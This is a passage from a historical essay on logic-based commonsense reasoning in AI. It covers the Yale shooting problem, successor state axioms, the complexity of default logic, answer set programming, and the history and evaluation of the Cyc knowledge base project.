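which lets a program assume that any fact f is normal with respect to any event e in any situation s, if that is consistent. The theory has two extensions, corresponding to the two models. McDermott and Doyle's logic also produces two sets of beliefs. Replacing the notation for situations with a temporal logic of McDermott's made no difference in any of the three systems.

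Reiter had suggested that a reasoner should pick one extension and work within it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott replied that default logic offers no way to single out one extension, so a logic that yields both a sensible extension and a silly one has not represented the problem. The shooting story also involved a new kind of conflict. Two rules clash in Nixon's case, but the shooting story has only one rule, and assuming that things are normal at one moment makes it possible to prove that they are abnormal at another.

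### Preferring changes that come late

Hanks and McDermott saw that the expected model differs from the other because the reasoner assumes normality in chronological order, so abnormality comes as late as possible. Yoav Shoham built a logic around this preference and showed that, for a restricted class of theories, it selects a unique model. Vladimir Lifschitz proposed pointwise circumscription, which minimises abnormality one combination of fact, event and situation at a time, in an order the writer specifies. If the writer puts combinations with earlier situations first, the gun stays loaded and the victim dies.

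Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* gave a precise rule for comparing models. Model A is at least as good as model B if every fact that stops holding in A either stops holding at the same time in B or stops holding after some change that occurs only in B. In Kautz's version of the story, the gun is fired at time 3, which also empties it. In the expected model, the victim dies and the gun becomes empty at time 4. In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded at time 2 or 3. The expected model is at least as good because this earlier change occurs only in the unwanted model. The reverse comparison fails because nothing changes in the expected model before time 4.

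Kautz then described a case that his own rule gets wrong. He parks his car in the morning and learns at time 1000 that it is gone. The rule delays the disappearance for as long as the facts allow, so it implies that the car vanished in the last instant before he found out. Someone could just as well have stolen it five minutes after he parked. Preferring late changes works for predicting what will follow from known events, but not for working out what happened earlier from an observed result. Kautz thought that the rule used the order of time as a substitute for the order of causes, and that persistence required a richer theory of causation.

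Even for prediction, a preference about time is not always right. Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, one might reasonably assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also objected to these repairs more generally. Circumscription was supposed to be one simple addition to logic that would minimise the right things in any domain. With the new versions, one first had to work out which conclusions were sensible and then find a complicated axiom that yielded them. "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion," they wrote, and restating that criterion as an axiom added little. They allowed that such an axiom would be worth having if it led to unforeseen conclusions, but its consequences were hard to work out in a theory of any size.

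Other researchers reasoned about causes directly. In the unwanted model, the gun becomes unloaded without a cause, because no axiom gives waiting any effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long line of work, by Lifschitz among others, on logics that minimise uncaused changes, and calls this approach the most likely to be of lasting importance.

Andrew Baker found in 1989 that ordinary circumscription could also give the right answer if one changed what it could vary. He required a situation to exist for every combination of facts, so there is always one in which the person is alive and the gun is loaded. Shooting in that situation is abnormal whatever happens in the story. The expected model therefore has only the abnormalities that every model has, while a model in which the gun unloads itself has one more.

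Many other proposals did worse. By 1989, researchers had found technical flaws in most of them through further analysis, "most of it over coffee tables", according to the conference paper *Temporal Projection and Explanation*.

### Reiter's successor state axioms

Some researchers avoided default logic. In 1987 Andrew Haas suggested listing the actions that can produce each change, instead of the facts that each action does not change. Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* gives the example of a robot that must have put an object down if it was holding the object and no longer is. This rule implies that any other action leaves the object in the robot's grip, so nobody has to state that separately for each action.

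Reiter turned this idea into a standard form in 1991. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, set out the derivation. The writer begins with ordinary axioms about effects. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb that explodes next to an object breaks it, and repairing an object makes it unbroken. The writer then assumes that this list is complete, so if an object has become broken, one of the first two things must have happened, and if it has stopped being broken, somebody must have repaired it. Together these statements are equivalent to a single axiom for each fluent F:

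F(do(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. P(a, s) is the condition under which the action makes F true, and N(a, s) is the condition under which it makes F false. So F holds after an action exactly when the action made it true, or F already held and the action did not make it false. Reiter called this a successor state axiom.

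In the shooting story, the two fluents need these axioms:

- loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)
- alive(do(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬[a = shoot ∧ loaded(s)]

The gun is loaded after someone loads it, and it is still loaded after the wait because it was loaded before. The person is alive until the shot and dead after it. Each step is a deduction in classical logic, and no second model exists in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait.

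Listing what each action leaves unchanged takes about 2 × A × F axioms for A actions and F fluents, because each action can leave a fluent true or leave it false. For 100 actions and 100 fluents, that is about 20,000 axioms. Reiter's method needs only 100 successor state axioms, 100 axioms stating when each action is possible, and axioms stating that actions with different names are different actions. The successor state axioms also stay manageable in length, because each mentions only the actions that affect its fluent.

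Several assumptions make this possible:

- The writer has listed every way in which an action can change each fluent.
- No action makes the same fluent both true and false in the same circumstances.
- Every action has a definite outcome, so tossing a coin does not fit.
- Relatively few actions affect each fluent.

The basic version also cannot represent durations, simultaneous actions or hidden events. If Kautz knows everything he did after parking, and none of it moves the car, then the axioms imply that the car is still there. Seeing an empty space contradicts them. The formalism cannot represent an unseen theft, whereas the preference for late changes gave a bad account of it.

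The logic is monotonic, so adding axioms never removes a conclusion, and the person who maintains the axioms has to revise them instead. If we learn that a child sometimes empties the gun, we have to add this effect to the list and derive a new axiom for "loaded" to replace the old one. A program can do this automatically, but the old conclusion disappears because we have replaced a premise, which classical logic always permitted.

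Having few axioms does not by itself make reasoning fast. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, how much one has to write, from the inferential frame problem, how much work it takes to conclude that things have stayed the same. He credits successor state axioms with solving only the first. In a 50-step plan, a program may still have to carry a fact through every step even if no step affects it. Thielscher tried to avoid this in his fluent calculus by updating a description of the whole state.

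The successor state axioms did have a practical use in GOLOG, a programming language for controlling robots. A programmer might write a procedure for clearing a table: while anything is on the table, pick something up and put it on the floor. To find a sequence of basic actions that carries this out, the interpreter has to compute what will be on the table after each action, which it does using the axioms.

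### What was still open around 2000

Researchers had reasonably good solutions to the narrow frame problem by then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* judges that several adequate solutions now exist, but notes that a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. In the mid-2010s, Davis and Marcus's *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* described the conditions under which researchers largely understood prediction and planning. Events had to happen one at a time, and only the states before and after them could matter. Every change had to result from an event, and every event had to have a determined outcome. There could be only one actor, who had to know everything relevant about the starting state and about outside events. Researchers knew a good deal about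 relaxing each of these conditions, but ordinary life tends to violate several at once.

The indirect effects of actions were one difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Fangzhen Lin's example of a suitcase with two locks, which is open exactly when both locks are. If the left lock is already open, opening the right one also opens the suitcase, but a program that assumes an action changes only what its description mentions will conclude that the suitcase is still shut.

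The qualification problem got much less attention. Defaults let a writer add obstacles to an action later, but the standard treatments handled failure oddly. In some of them, a person can perform the action of spending a million dollars at any time, and if he has no money, the action has no guaranteed effect. The standard treatments lacked a distinction that people use all the time when planning a day, between an action someone cannot attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, and one he can attempt but fail at, such as withdrawing more than his bank balance.

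Leora Morgenstern, who had developed a rival theory with Lynn Stein, criticised the proposed solutions as a group in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her main complaint was that solutions based on the situation calculus (McCarthy and Hayes's notation for situations and actions) did not appear to extend to simultaneous actions or to reasoners with incomplete knowledge. She also objected that the early causal theories could not be used to reason backwards, a fault Kautz had also found in the preference for late changes. Her own theory preferred models in which events happen for a reason, but it required a rather complicated definition of what counts as a reason.

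The shooting story had shown that a small example could expose a faulty logic, but it left out nearly everything people know about guns, so it could not show whether a sound logic was useful for common sense. Miller and Morgenstern therefore collected harder problems in *Common Sense Problem Page*. The best known, which Davis contributed, is about cracking an egg. *The Egg Cracking Problem* (Chavez, 2001) describes a cook who cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl and then separates the halves of the shell over the bowl. A solution should explain why this works and what would happen if the details changed, for example if the egg were hard-boiled or the bowl were made of paper.

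Shanahan, in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, complained that most logicists invented logics and studied their properties but made little effort to use them. In the spirit of Hayes's manifesto, he wrote out a theory of egg cracking in the event calculus, another logic of actions and time. *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (Morgenstern, 2001) treats the same problem in 52 journal pages. Hedblom (2019) objected that these long axiomatisations offered little conceptual clarity and bore little resemblance to human thinking.

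Much of a theory of eggs might be reusable for nuts and bottles, so its length is not a decisive objection. But Hayes had wanted a theory of the whole everyday physical world, and two decades later a single kitchen action was still enough for a research paper. The announcement of the *Ninth International Symposium on Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (2009) acknowledged that researchers still had "very little idea how to program computers to do well at commonsense tasks". The later survey *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* describes time as the only domain where representing the knowledge is close to solved. It reports considerable work on space, physics and people's everyday psychology, though much is still unknown, and very little work on biology or social institutions.

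Logicists had expected the work to be slow. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (October 1986), an unsigned draft reply to McDermott preserved among McCarthy's computer files, lists the frame problem, the qualification problem and preferences about time as difficulties, but remains optimistic. It argues that geometry and the behaviour of computer programs became subjects for deduction only after years of "painfully slow progress", and that there was no reason to expect commonsense physics to be easier. The comparison is fair about the pace, but it assumes that common sense will eventually take a mathematical form, as geometry did.

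### What default reasoning costs

In 1992 Georg Gottlob proved that, in general, reasoning with defaults takes machines more time than reasoning without them. Many researchers had hoped that jumping to conclusions would save time.

His result concerns propositional logic, where sentences contain no variables. Even there, it is hard to tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. A program may have to search through an exponential number of ways of making the parts true or false, although it can check any one of them quickly. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete, and know no method that is fast in every case. Default logic adds a second search, for a set of defaults that apply together. With 100 defaults, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to choose from, or about 10³⁰. To check one of these sets, the program has to solve consistency problems that are themselves hard.

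Deciding whether a theory has an extension, or whether at least one extension contains a given sentence, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether every extension contains the sentence is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Both classes are on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. Brewka and colleagues explain that the two sources of difficulty, classical inference and the search through the defaults, are independent. Even with a perfect theorem prover that settled every question of classical logic in one step, the search would remain as hard as an NP-complete problem. It is therefore very unlikely that anyone can add general default reasoning to an ordinary theorem prover with only a modest increase in computation.

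These results describe the worst case, and many theories people write in practice may be much easier. Theories with variables are harder in principle. In classical first-order logic, a program can eventually find a proof of anything that follows, though it may search forever for a proof of something that doesn't. In default logic, no algorithm can confirm every conclusion that follows.

A program also cannot always save effort by looking only at the defaults that bear on its question. A single default about an unrelated subject can leave a theory with no extension, so the program may have to examine every rule it has. Bar-Hillel had asked how a machine would pick out the facts that mattered, and with general default logic it might not be able to. Theories with only normal defaults avoid this problem. Default logic also partly makes up for the computation it requires by expressing some bodies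 of knowledge exponentially more briefly than classical logic can.

### Rules that run one way

The default logics became practical through a link to Prolog, a programming language based on logic, that few people had noticed. Prolog has long had an operator that, like Planner's THNOT, succeeds when a proof fails. In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux observed that a Prolog rule with this operator resembles one of Reiter's defaults. Lifschitz remarks in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that partial implementations of default logic therefore already existed when Reiter published it in 1980, but nobody had thought to use them that way.

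Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz gave such programs an exact meaning with their stable models, which they introduced in 1988 and later extended to answer sets. A rule has the form

C ← A, not B

and allows a program to conclude C if it has derived A and has not derived B. As in Reiter's logic, one guesses the final set of conclusions and then checks the guess. Delete every rule that has "not B" in it for some B in the guess. Remove the remaining "not" conditions, which the guess satisfies. If the conclusions that follow from the remaining rules are exactly the guess, it is an answer set. Answer set programming consists of describing a problem so that its answer sets are the solutions.

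The shooting story takes four rules, where f stands for either "alive" or "loaded" and t for a time:

- loaded(t+1) ← load(t)
- ¬alive(t+1) ← shoot(t), loaded(t)
- f(t+1) ← f(t), not ¬f(t+1)
- ¬f(t+1) ← ¬f(t), not f(t+1)

Under the last two, a fact stays true, or stays false, unless the program derives the opposite. *The Yale shooting problem*, a program file from New Mexico State University, encodes the story in nearly the same way. According to a comment in the file, an earlier version lacked the rule that things do not change by themselves.

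Suppose that at time 0 the victim is alive and someone loads the unloaded gun, and that at time 2 someone shoots. The unwanted answer requires the gun to be unloaded at time 2. Only the last rule could yield that, and only if the gun was unloaded at time 1, but the first rule makes it loaded then. Since nothing supports the conclusion that the gun is unloaded at time 2, the third rule keeps it loaded, and the second rule makes the victim dead at time 3. The victim therefore dies in the program's only answer set.

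In the original axioms, the unwanted model depended on using the third axiom in reverse to infer that the gun was not loaded because the victim is alive. Classical logic allows this step because "if A then B" implies "if not B then not A". A rule with an arrow does not allow it, so the program can reason only from a loaded gun to a dead victim.

In 1980 Reiter proposed a default specifically for the frame problem, which lets a fact persist directly if that is consistent. Hanks and McDermott instead tested a default about abnormality, so in Lifschitz's view they had not refuted Reiter's idea, although most people thought they had. Lifschitz is right about what they tested, but Reiter's default would not have been enough by itself. If the effect of shooting remains an ordinary implication, a program can still begin by assuming that the victim survives the shot, infer that the gun was unloaded,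 and so block the default that would have kept it loaded. The solution also requires writing effects as one-way rules, which Lifschitz credits to Hudson Turner's work in 1997.

One-way rules also help with the suitcase. A programmer can write a rule that the suitcase is open whenever both locks are open. When someone opens the second lock, the program derives that the suitcase is open, and this blocks the rule that would have kept it shut. The programmer doesn't have to list the suitcase opening among the effects of opening a lock. Baral and Gelfond (2005) claim that a similar approach gives a simple solution to the frame problem for a broad class of changing domains, without the unintended models of early circumscription.

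The language is more limited, however, because the parts of a rule have to be simple statements or their negations. Lifschitz admits that it is not clear how to translate an axiom such as "A or B" into rules of this form. But the restriction removes one of the two sources of complexity, because a program can check whether simple statements are consistent just by looking for a statement and its negation. The program still has to search among the defaults, but programmers had been getting much better at such searches.

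### What people use the solvers for

Given the rules "p if not q" and "q if not p", which have the same structure as the Nixon example, Prolog loops until it runs out of memory. Answer set solvers such as smodels, dlv and clingo print both answers. They replace the variables with the names of particular objects, simplifying the program as they go, then search for answer sets with methods borrowed from fast programs for propositional logic. Palla (2012) contrasts their efficiency with circumscription and default logic, which are expressive but lack efficient implementations.

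For planning, a programmer describes the starting state, the possible actions and the goal, and each answer set is a plan that reaches the goal. Lifschitz's main example of a serious application is the RCS Advisor, a program for the Space Shuttle. It checked whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre in space with its Reaction Control System after several parts had failed. One of its rules is that a wire keeps its value unless the program derives a different one, the same kind of rule that keeps the gun loaded in the Yale shooting problem.

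The designers had a reason to prefer this to explanation closure, the method of listing the causes of every change. Flipping a switch on the shuttle directly changes only the switch, and everything else follows from rules about how the system works. Explanation closure does not easily handle such indirect effects. According to Lifschitz, the shuttle program completed the rehabilitation of Reiter's default by 2001. Lifschitz helped to invent answer sets, so he is not a neutral judge, but the program did a real job that required solving the frame problem in practice. *Representing Actions in Logic-Based Languages* (Yang, 2014), a dissertation that Lifschitz supervised, describes the frame problem as solved.

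The shuttle is also an easier case than the egg because engineers designed it, so they could list its switches and wires and how each part affects the others. A solver works out the consequences of such a list, but somebody still has to write it. Davis and Marcus reported that as of 2014 few commercial systems made any significant use of automated commonsense reasoning.

Another line of work kept the idea of exceptions but relied less on logical formulas. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which records the support for each belief so that a program can identify which beliefs to withdraw when something changes. A belief whose support includes the absence of another belief is a default. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Doyle's emphasis on how arguments interact led to abstract argumentation, which remains an active field.

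In Phan Minh Dung's 1995 version of argumentation, a program ignores what the arguments contain and considers only which arguments attack which others. Suppose one argument is that Tweety flies because he is a bird. A second attacks it because Tweety is a penguin, and a third attacks the second because this penguin has tied on wings. Nothing attacks the third argument, so the program accepts it, rejects the second, and can accept the first again. If two arguments attack each other, as in Nixon's case, there are two acceptable positions, just as there were two extensions in default logic.

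More recently, researchers have combined answer set solvers with language models. The language model translates ordinary text into facts and rules, and the solver works out what follows. People no longer have to write the rules, and the solver follows an exact definition of when to withdraw a conclusion. However, the solver cannot check the translation. If the language model leaves out an exception that is only implied in the text, the solver will reach a wrong answer even though its reasoning is valid.

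## The case for entering the knowledge by hand

By the mid-1980s the logicists had several formal languages for defaults and very little commonsense knowledge written in any of them. Douglas Lenat thought the knowledge was the part that mattered. In 1984 he started Cyc (short for "encyclopedia") at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. The project's staff would type in what everybody knows. Lenat led the work until his death in 2023.

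### Why a program would need a million concepts

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, based their argument on the success of expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum had helped build one of the first, Dendral, which worked out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds reduced these to about 15 million, and rules about mass spectra and basic chemistry to about 1 million. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left a single structure. Dendral succeeded because of the chemical knowledge in its rules. Many useful tasks were narrow enough for a program to perform competently with 50 to 1,000 if-then rules.

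Such a program failed badly outside its narrow task. If a user entered the details of an old car with reddish patches, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might answer that the car had measles. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit does better because she can fall back on general electronics, on switching it off and on, or on a comparison with leaking water pipes. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program in an unexpected situation needs increasingly general knowledge to fall back on, and knowledge of remote subjects to draw analogies from.

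They considered two alternatives to entering the knowledge by hand, and thought the same shortage of knowledge blocked both. One was to have the program learn by reading. But a reader of "Napoleon died on St Helena. Wellington was saddened" should be able to tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, which takes knowledge about death and grief that the sentences don't contain. The other was to have the program learn by discovery, as Lenat had tried with AM and Eurisko, which applied rules of thumb to mathematics and other fields. Both programs made discoveries and then stalled, and he blamed the small stock of knowledge they had started with.

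A program therefore had to know a lot before it could learn a lot. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed three stages. People would first enter a large, broad knowledge base by hand. Once it contained enough, the program would acquire knowledge faster by reading. When it had caught up with humanity, it would do its own research. They expected full breadth to require about a million concepts. One estimate came from multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Minsky's was based on four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Entering the million concepts would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade, but 20–50% of them might be enough.

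Lenat and Feigenbaum called their evidence overwhelming for the claim that knowledge gives programs their power, moderate for the three stages, and merely suggestive for the claim that it could all happen before 2000. Dendral supports only the first claim. It shows that knowledge of chemistry shrinks a search in chemistry, but it doesn't show that a program with enough general knowledge will start to read.

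### What the staff entered, and in what form

Cyc's staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, looking less for what each sentence stated than for what its writer assumed the reader knew. If an article mentions that a smelter consumes coke to turn ore into metal, then coke and ore must be worth less than the metal. The staff would enter that and then generalise it to the rule that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them. Lenat wanted whatever the articles took for granted about water, rather than the deep theory of liquids Hayes had wanted in his manifesto. Lenat expected these assumptions to come close to what everyone knows and needs to know.

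In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had little patience with logicians. "Formalizing has never driven any early science along," they wrote, and they attributed the wish to formalize to physics-envy. Cyc began with a language of frames and slots, much like Minsky's. By the time of *CYC* (Lenat 1995), the staff had replaced it with predicate logic plus some extensions, because slots were awkward for expressing that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio, or that Israel believes the United States wanted something. This brought Lenat's notation close to McCarthy's, but he still refused to wait for a general theory of time, space or causation. He had his staff enter several partial theories that together covered the common cases.

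Cyc's knowledge consists of assertions about concepts. A well-chosen general assertion can replace many particular ones. In 1995 Cyc had about a thousand occupations. Instead of entering a million rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons", the staff entered one default, that two occupations are more or less unconnected unless one is a kind of the other, and a thousand or so facts like "surgeons are doctors".

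Nearly every assertion in Cyc is true only by default. At first the staff gave each one a number for how certain it was. Builders of expert systems already knew that people would adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place of such numbers to make one rule override another. With dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable. The staff dropped the numbers, except where they had real statistics, and could instead assert that one default is less likely to hold than another. To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments for and against and compares them.

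The staff also sorted the assertions into contexts called microtheories. Each microtheory rests on its own assumptions, so assertions in different microtheories can appear to contradict each other. In one of Lenat's examples, Fred and Mary are talking in an office, and someone asks Cyc whether Fred can see Mary's nose.

1. One microtheory covers ordinary situations. It assumes that people are healthy and sighted and that there is enough light, and it contains the default that you can see other people's noses.
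2. The office fits these assumptions, so Cyc has an argument for "yes". It finds none for "no", and answers "yes".
3. The lights go out. The microtheory for total darkness contains the assertion that you cannot see anything, which gives Cyc an argument for "no".
4. Cyc may import the default about noses into this microtheory, but must bring along any assumption that the two do not share. The imported version is that you can see other people's noses if there is enough light.
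5. There is no light, so the imported default supports nothing. The only remaining argument is for "no".

Cyc withdraws its conclusion without anyone editing the rule about noses. The writer of that rule did not have to foresee darkness either, as long as somebody recorded the assumption about light.

If arguments remain on both sides, Cyc needs a reason to prefer one. For Tweety the penguin, the staff could enter that the default about birds is less reliable than the one about penguins. McCarthy's priorities among abnormalities worked similarly, and a person had to supply those too. Lenat gave up completeness, which the logicians had insisted on, so Cyc may miss conclusions that follow from its knowledge base. In return, the staff could use a very expressive language and still get answers in a reasonable time. They also did not try to make the whole knowledge base consistent. Lenat and Feigenbaum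 thought that local consistency was enough, and that a program that derived a contradiction should back up and try another route.

### The forecasts and the record

In 1990 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha reported that the project was on schedule. Five years later Lenat wrote that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million assertions, and that Cyc was moving towards the point where it could support reading and machine learning. He had "very high" hopes for both in the next ten years. The prototypes he described were more modest, such as one that checked databases for violations of common sense, like employees recorded as hired before they were born.

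The knowledge base kept growing. According to Davis and Marcus, OpenCyc 4.0, the public version released in June 2012, contained 239,000 concepts and 2,039,000 facts, most of them about which categories belong to which. ResearchCyc, which researchers could license, had 500,000 concepts and 5 million facts. In *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), Cycorp, the company Lenat had formed to continue the project, put the number of rules in the tens of millions.

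These sizes count against the 1987 argument. ResearchCyc had reached the top of the range that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought might be enough, yet Cyc did not begin to learn mainly by reading. A defender could reply that much of the content was specialised and the commonsense part was still too small, which outsiders cannot check, or that the threshold is higher than anyone guessed. But if defenders raise the threshold after every such failure, entering more knowledge can never show that there is no threshold.

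Several groups have reported useful applications of Cyc, and Davis and Marcus list improving web searches, answering questions and analysing intelligence reports among them. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cycorp's partner company Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and Cyc was supposed to return the right patients with the chain of reasoning that selected each one. Such explanations are an advantage of explicit rules. These jobs may not have needed much common sense, though, since most of the commercial uses known outside the company resemble ordinary expert systems or tools for combining databases.

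Nobody has published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc knows and can do, though some organisations have evaluated it privately. The project's original aim was to encode 400 sample articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, along with all the background knowledge a reader would need. Davis and Marcus found that the project seemed to have silently abandoned this goal early on. They thought that might have been wise, but they could find no other measure of progress to replace it.

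Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, explains why Cyc is hard for outsiders to evaluate. It has no single task whose results can be judged, as a translation program does. Checking whether its assertions are true would tell us little, because people wrote them and nearly all are presumably true. How much common sense is missing matters more, but nobody has a list of common sense to compare Cyc with. Cyc must also keep irrelevant rules from interfering with its reasoning, which Davis suspected was harder than having enough relevant ones. The few inferences Cyc's staff had published were mostly simple ones about categories.

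### What outsiders found when they tried it

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc project in 1994 to test the system. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion of *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a 2001 newspaper article about Cyc, compared Pratt's visit with a later Pentagon test in which Cyc did well, and saw no conflict between them. In the contributor's view, Cyc was very good at combining facts and finding inconsistencies between databases, as long as its concepts covered the subject. The Pentagon test apparently involved entering 300 pages of data and then asking questions about them, which Cyc and its trainers had practised. This second-hand account suggests that Cyc reasoned competently about prepared subjects, whereas Lenat had started the project to help programs with subjects that nobody had prepared.

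Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran studied ResearchCyc in 2010 and found it badly organised and very difficult to use. Davis and Marcus summarise their complaints. There were more than 20,000 microtheories, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. Redundant links obscured its structure, some microtheories were almost empty, and not all of them represented knowledge in the same way. Microtheories had let the staff avoid building one enormous consistent theory, but anyone adding a fact would have to decide which microtheory it belonged in.

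Davis observed in 2016 that most researchers used Wikipedia, WordNet (a database of word meanings) or other resources instead of Cyc. He compared this to mathematicians ignoring the standard algebra software and trying to extract answers from Wikipedia. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos had called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Davis thought the wording harsh, but found that even specialists in knowledge representation more or less shared the opinion. He also pointed out, however, that Cyc's customers had paid its bills for 30 years, so they must have been reasonably satisfied with something it provided.

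### An objection about meaning

Brian Cantwell Smith objected to the plan itself in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He thought that Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from broad intuitions about knowledge to a detailed construction project without a theory of how a program's symbols get their meaning. In his view, a representation's meaning depends partly on the situation and on how the system uses it. People reason while taking part in the world, and adding entries to an encyclopedia would not enable it to do the same.

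Lenat and Feigenbaum had already given part of their answer in 1987, when they argued that Cyc did not need to see or move so long as it had descriptions of seeing and moving detailed enough for it to understand people who do. They regarded the supposed limits in principle as engineering problems to be investigated by building the system. Microtheories later offered a way to handle situations, since a microtheory for a single moment in a conversation can fix what "now" and "he" refer to. In 2013 the philosopher Daniel Dennett called Cyc the most impressive AI implementation of "something like a language of thought".

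Microtheories answer only half of Smith's objection. They let Cyc represent that meaning varies with the situation, but they describe the situation in more sentences, and Smith could ask what gives those sentences their meaning. In practice, Cyc can answer the question about Mary's nose correctly without a body. To show that lacking a body matters, a critic would need to find questions that Cyc gets wrong because it lacks one and would still get wrong if given more sentences. Without a published evaluation, neither side could do much to settle the dispute.

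### Letting volunteers write the sentences

Cyc needed trained staff, who were slow and expensive. Around 2000, researchers at the MIT Media Lab tried a cheaper method with a website, Open Mind Common Sense, that invited the public to type in everyday facts in ordinary English. A related project, ConceptNet, turned the sentences into a network of concepts joined by labelled links. Communications of the ACM gives the example of a link labelled "causes" from "napping" to "energy".

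Volunteers could contribute a lot without learning any logic, and Davis and Marcus found that the volunteers' facts avoided the worst errors of programs that collect facts automatically from the web. When queried for things made of wood, a knowledge base built by volunteers returned mostly sensible answers, including tables, chairs, pencils and picture frames, although the top ten also contained the fragment "tree be plant and".

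Volunteers, however, did not analyse basic subjects such as time and space or carefully separate a word's different meanings. Reliable reasoning depends on both. A bare link between two concepts also cannot express conditions, such as needing light to see a nose. Lenat told Communications of the ACM that relations between two things, or even three or four, were not rich enough. People easily follow statements with five or more layers of belief, desire and expectation, and Cyc's language could express them.

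Yejin Choi, a researcher who collects commonsense knowledge from paid online workers, drew the opposite conclusion. She argued that natural language can express far more than anyone knows how to put into logical forms, and that abstract notation makes it hard for people to understand a knowledge base or add to it. Lenat was right that simple links leave out a great deal, but a number of researchers used ConceptNet, and hardly anyone outside the Cyc project used Cyc.

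### Why so few people tried

Davis and Marcus offer an explanation based more on incentives than on logic. Individual commonsense facts are easy to collect, but each is rarely useful because everyday situations vary so much. For example, a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it. Few texts mention this, and the robot will hardly ever need to know it, but there are so many other rare cases that the robot will keep meeting them. A program that covers a small fraction of common sense is therefore of little use. The large benefits come only when most of the work is finished, whereas software developers and their funders prefer projects that bring benefits at every stage.

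Lenat and Feigenbaum had made the same complaint in 1987, comparing the missing knowledge to a mattress in the road that drivers steer around instead of stopping to move. They argued that each researcher finds it quicker to spend six months building a system for a narrow version of the task than to spend ten years supplying the missing knowledge.

This explains well why Hayes's committee never met and why Cyc had so few rivals. It explains Cyc's own results less well, because Lenat did stop for ten years, with money from the consortium. Incentives probably mattered more after he formed Cycorp in the mid-1990s, when the project had to fund itself through contracts. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of the company's funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

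### Cyc and language models

In 2016 Lenat described Cyc as more or less done, and said that most of what remained belonged to particular fields such as finance or medicine. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc the following year. In its 2021 brochure, the company presented Cyc as an alternative to machine learning, which it criticised for finding correlations rather than causes, needing large amounts of data and being unable to explain its results.

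Two years later Lenat proposed combining Cyc with language models. He and Gary Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* in the summer of 2023, a few months after GPT-4 appeared. The paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy system should have, including explaining its conclusions, weighing arguments for and against, and withdrawing a conclusion when new information arrives. Lenat and Marcus thought that language models were fluent and broad but unreliable, and that Cyc could help by checking their answers against its own knowledge and rejecting false ones, or by producing true sentences for training them. The models could in turn translate between English and Cyc's logic, and suggest new assertions for Cyc.

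The last suggestion reverses the order of 1987, when Lenat expected hand-entered knowledge to make it possible for programs to read. As late as 1995, he wrote that statistics about words could not settle whether "they" means the police or the demonstrators in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Language models later learned to resolve most such pronouns from text alone. The case for Cyc in 2023 therefore rested on reliability instead of the earlier claim that programs could not learn to read without it.

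Lenat died at the end of August 2023, shortly after the paper came out. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) called Cyc a "magnificent experiment", although he had never managed to use it in his own work. In a history quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Yuxi Liu put the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, four times the money and ten times the labour estimated in 1987. Liu judged the project a failure because the breakthrough into learning that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came.

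Some researchers still want what Lenat set out to build. Oltramari, Paritosh and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed what a modern successor should contain and how to evaluate it. They consider it a critical gap that there is no general, widely available source of knowledge that people can verify, and say this hinders work such as robot planning and detecting false statements.

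## The case for probability in place of default rules

Cyc's staff had given up attaching numbers to their defaults. Another group of researchers thought that default reasoning needed numbers and that programs should combine them by the laws of probability. According to Parsons, they held the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 1985 because they felt the rest of the field was not giving them a fair hearing. Most researchers at the time believed that probabilistic methods needed too much data and computation for realistic problems.

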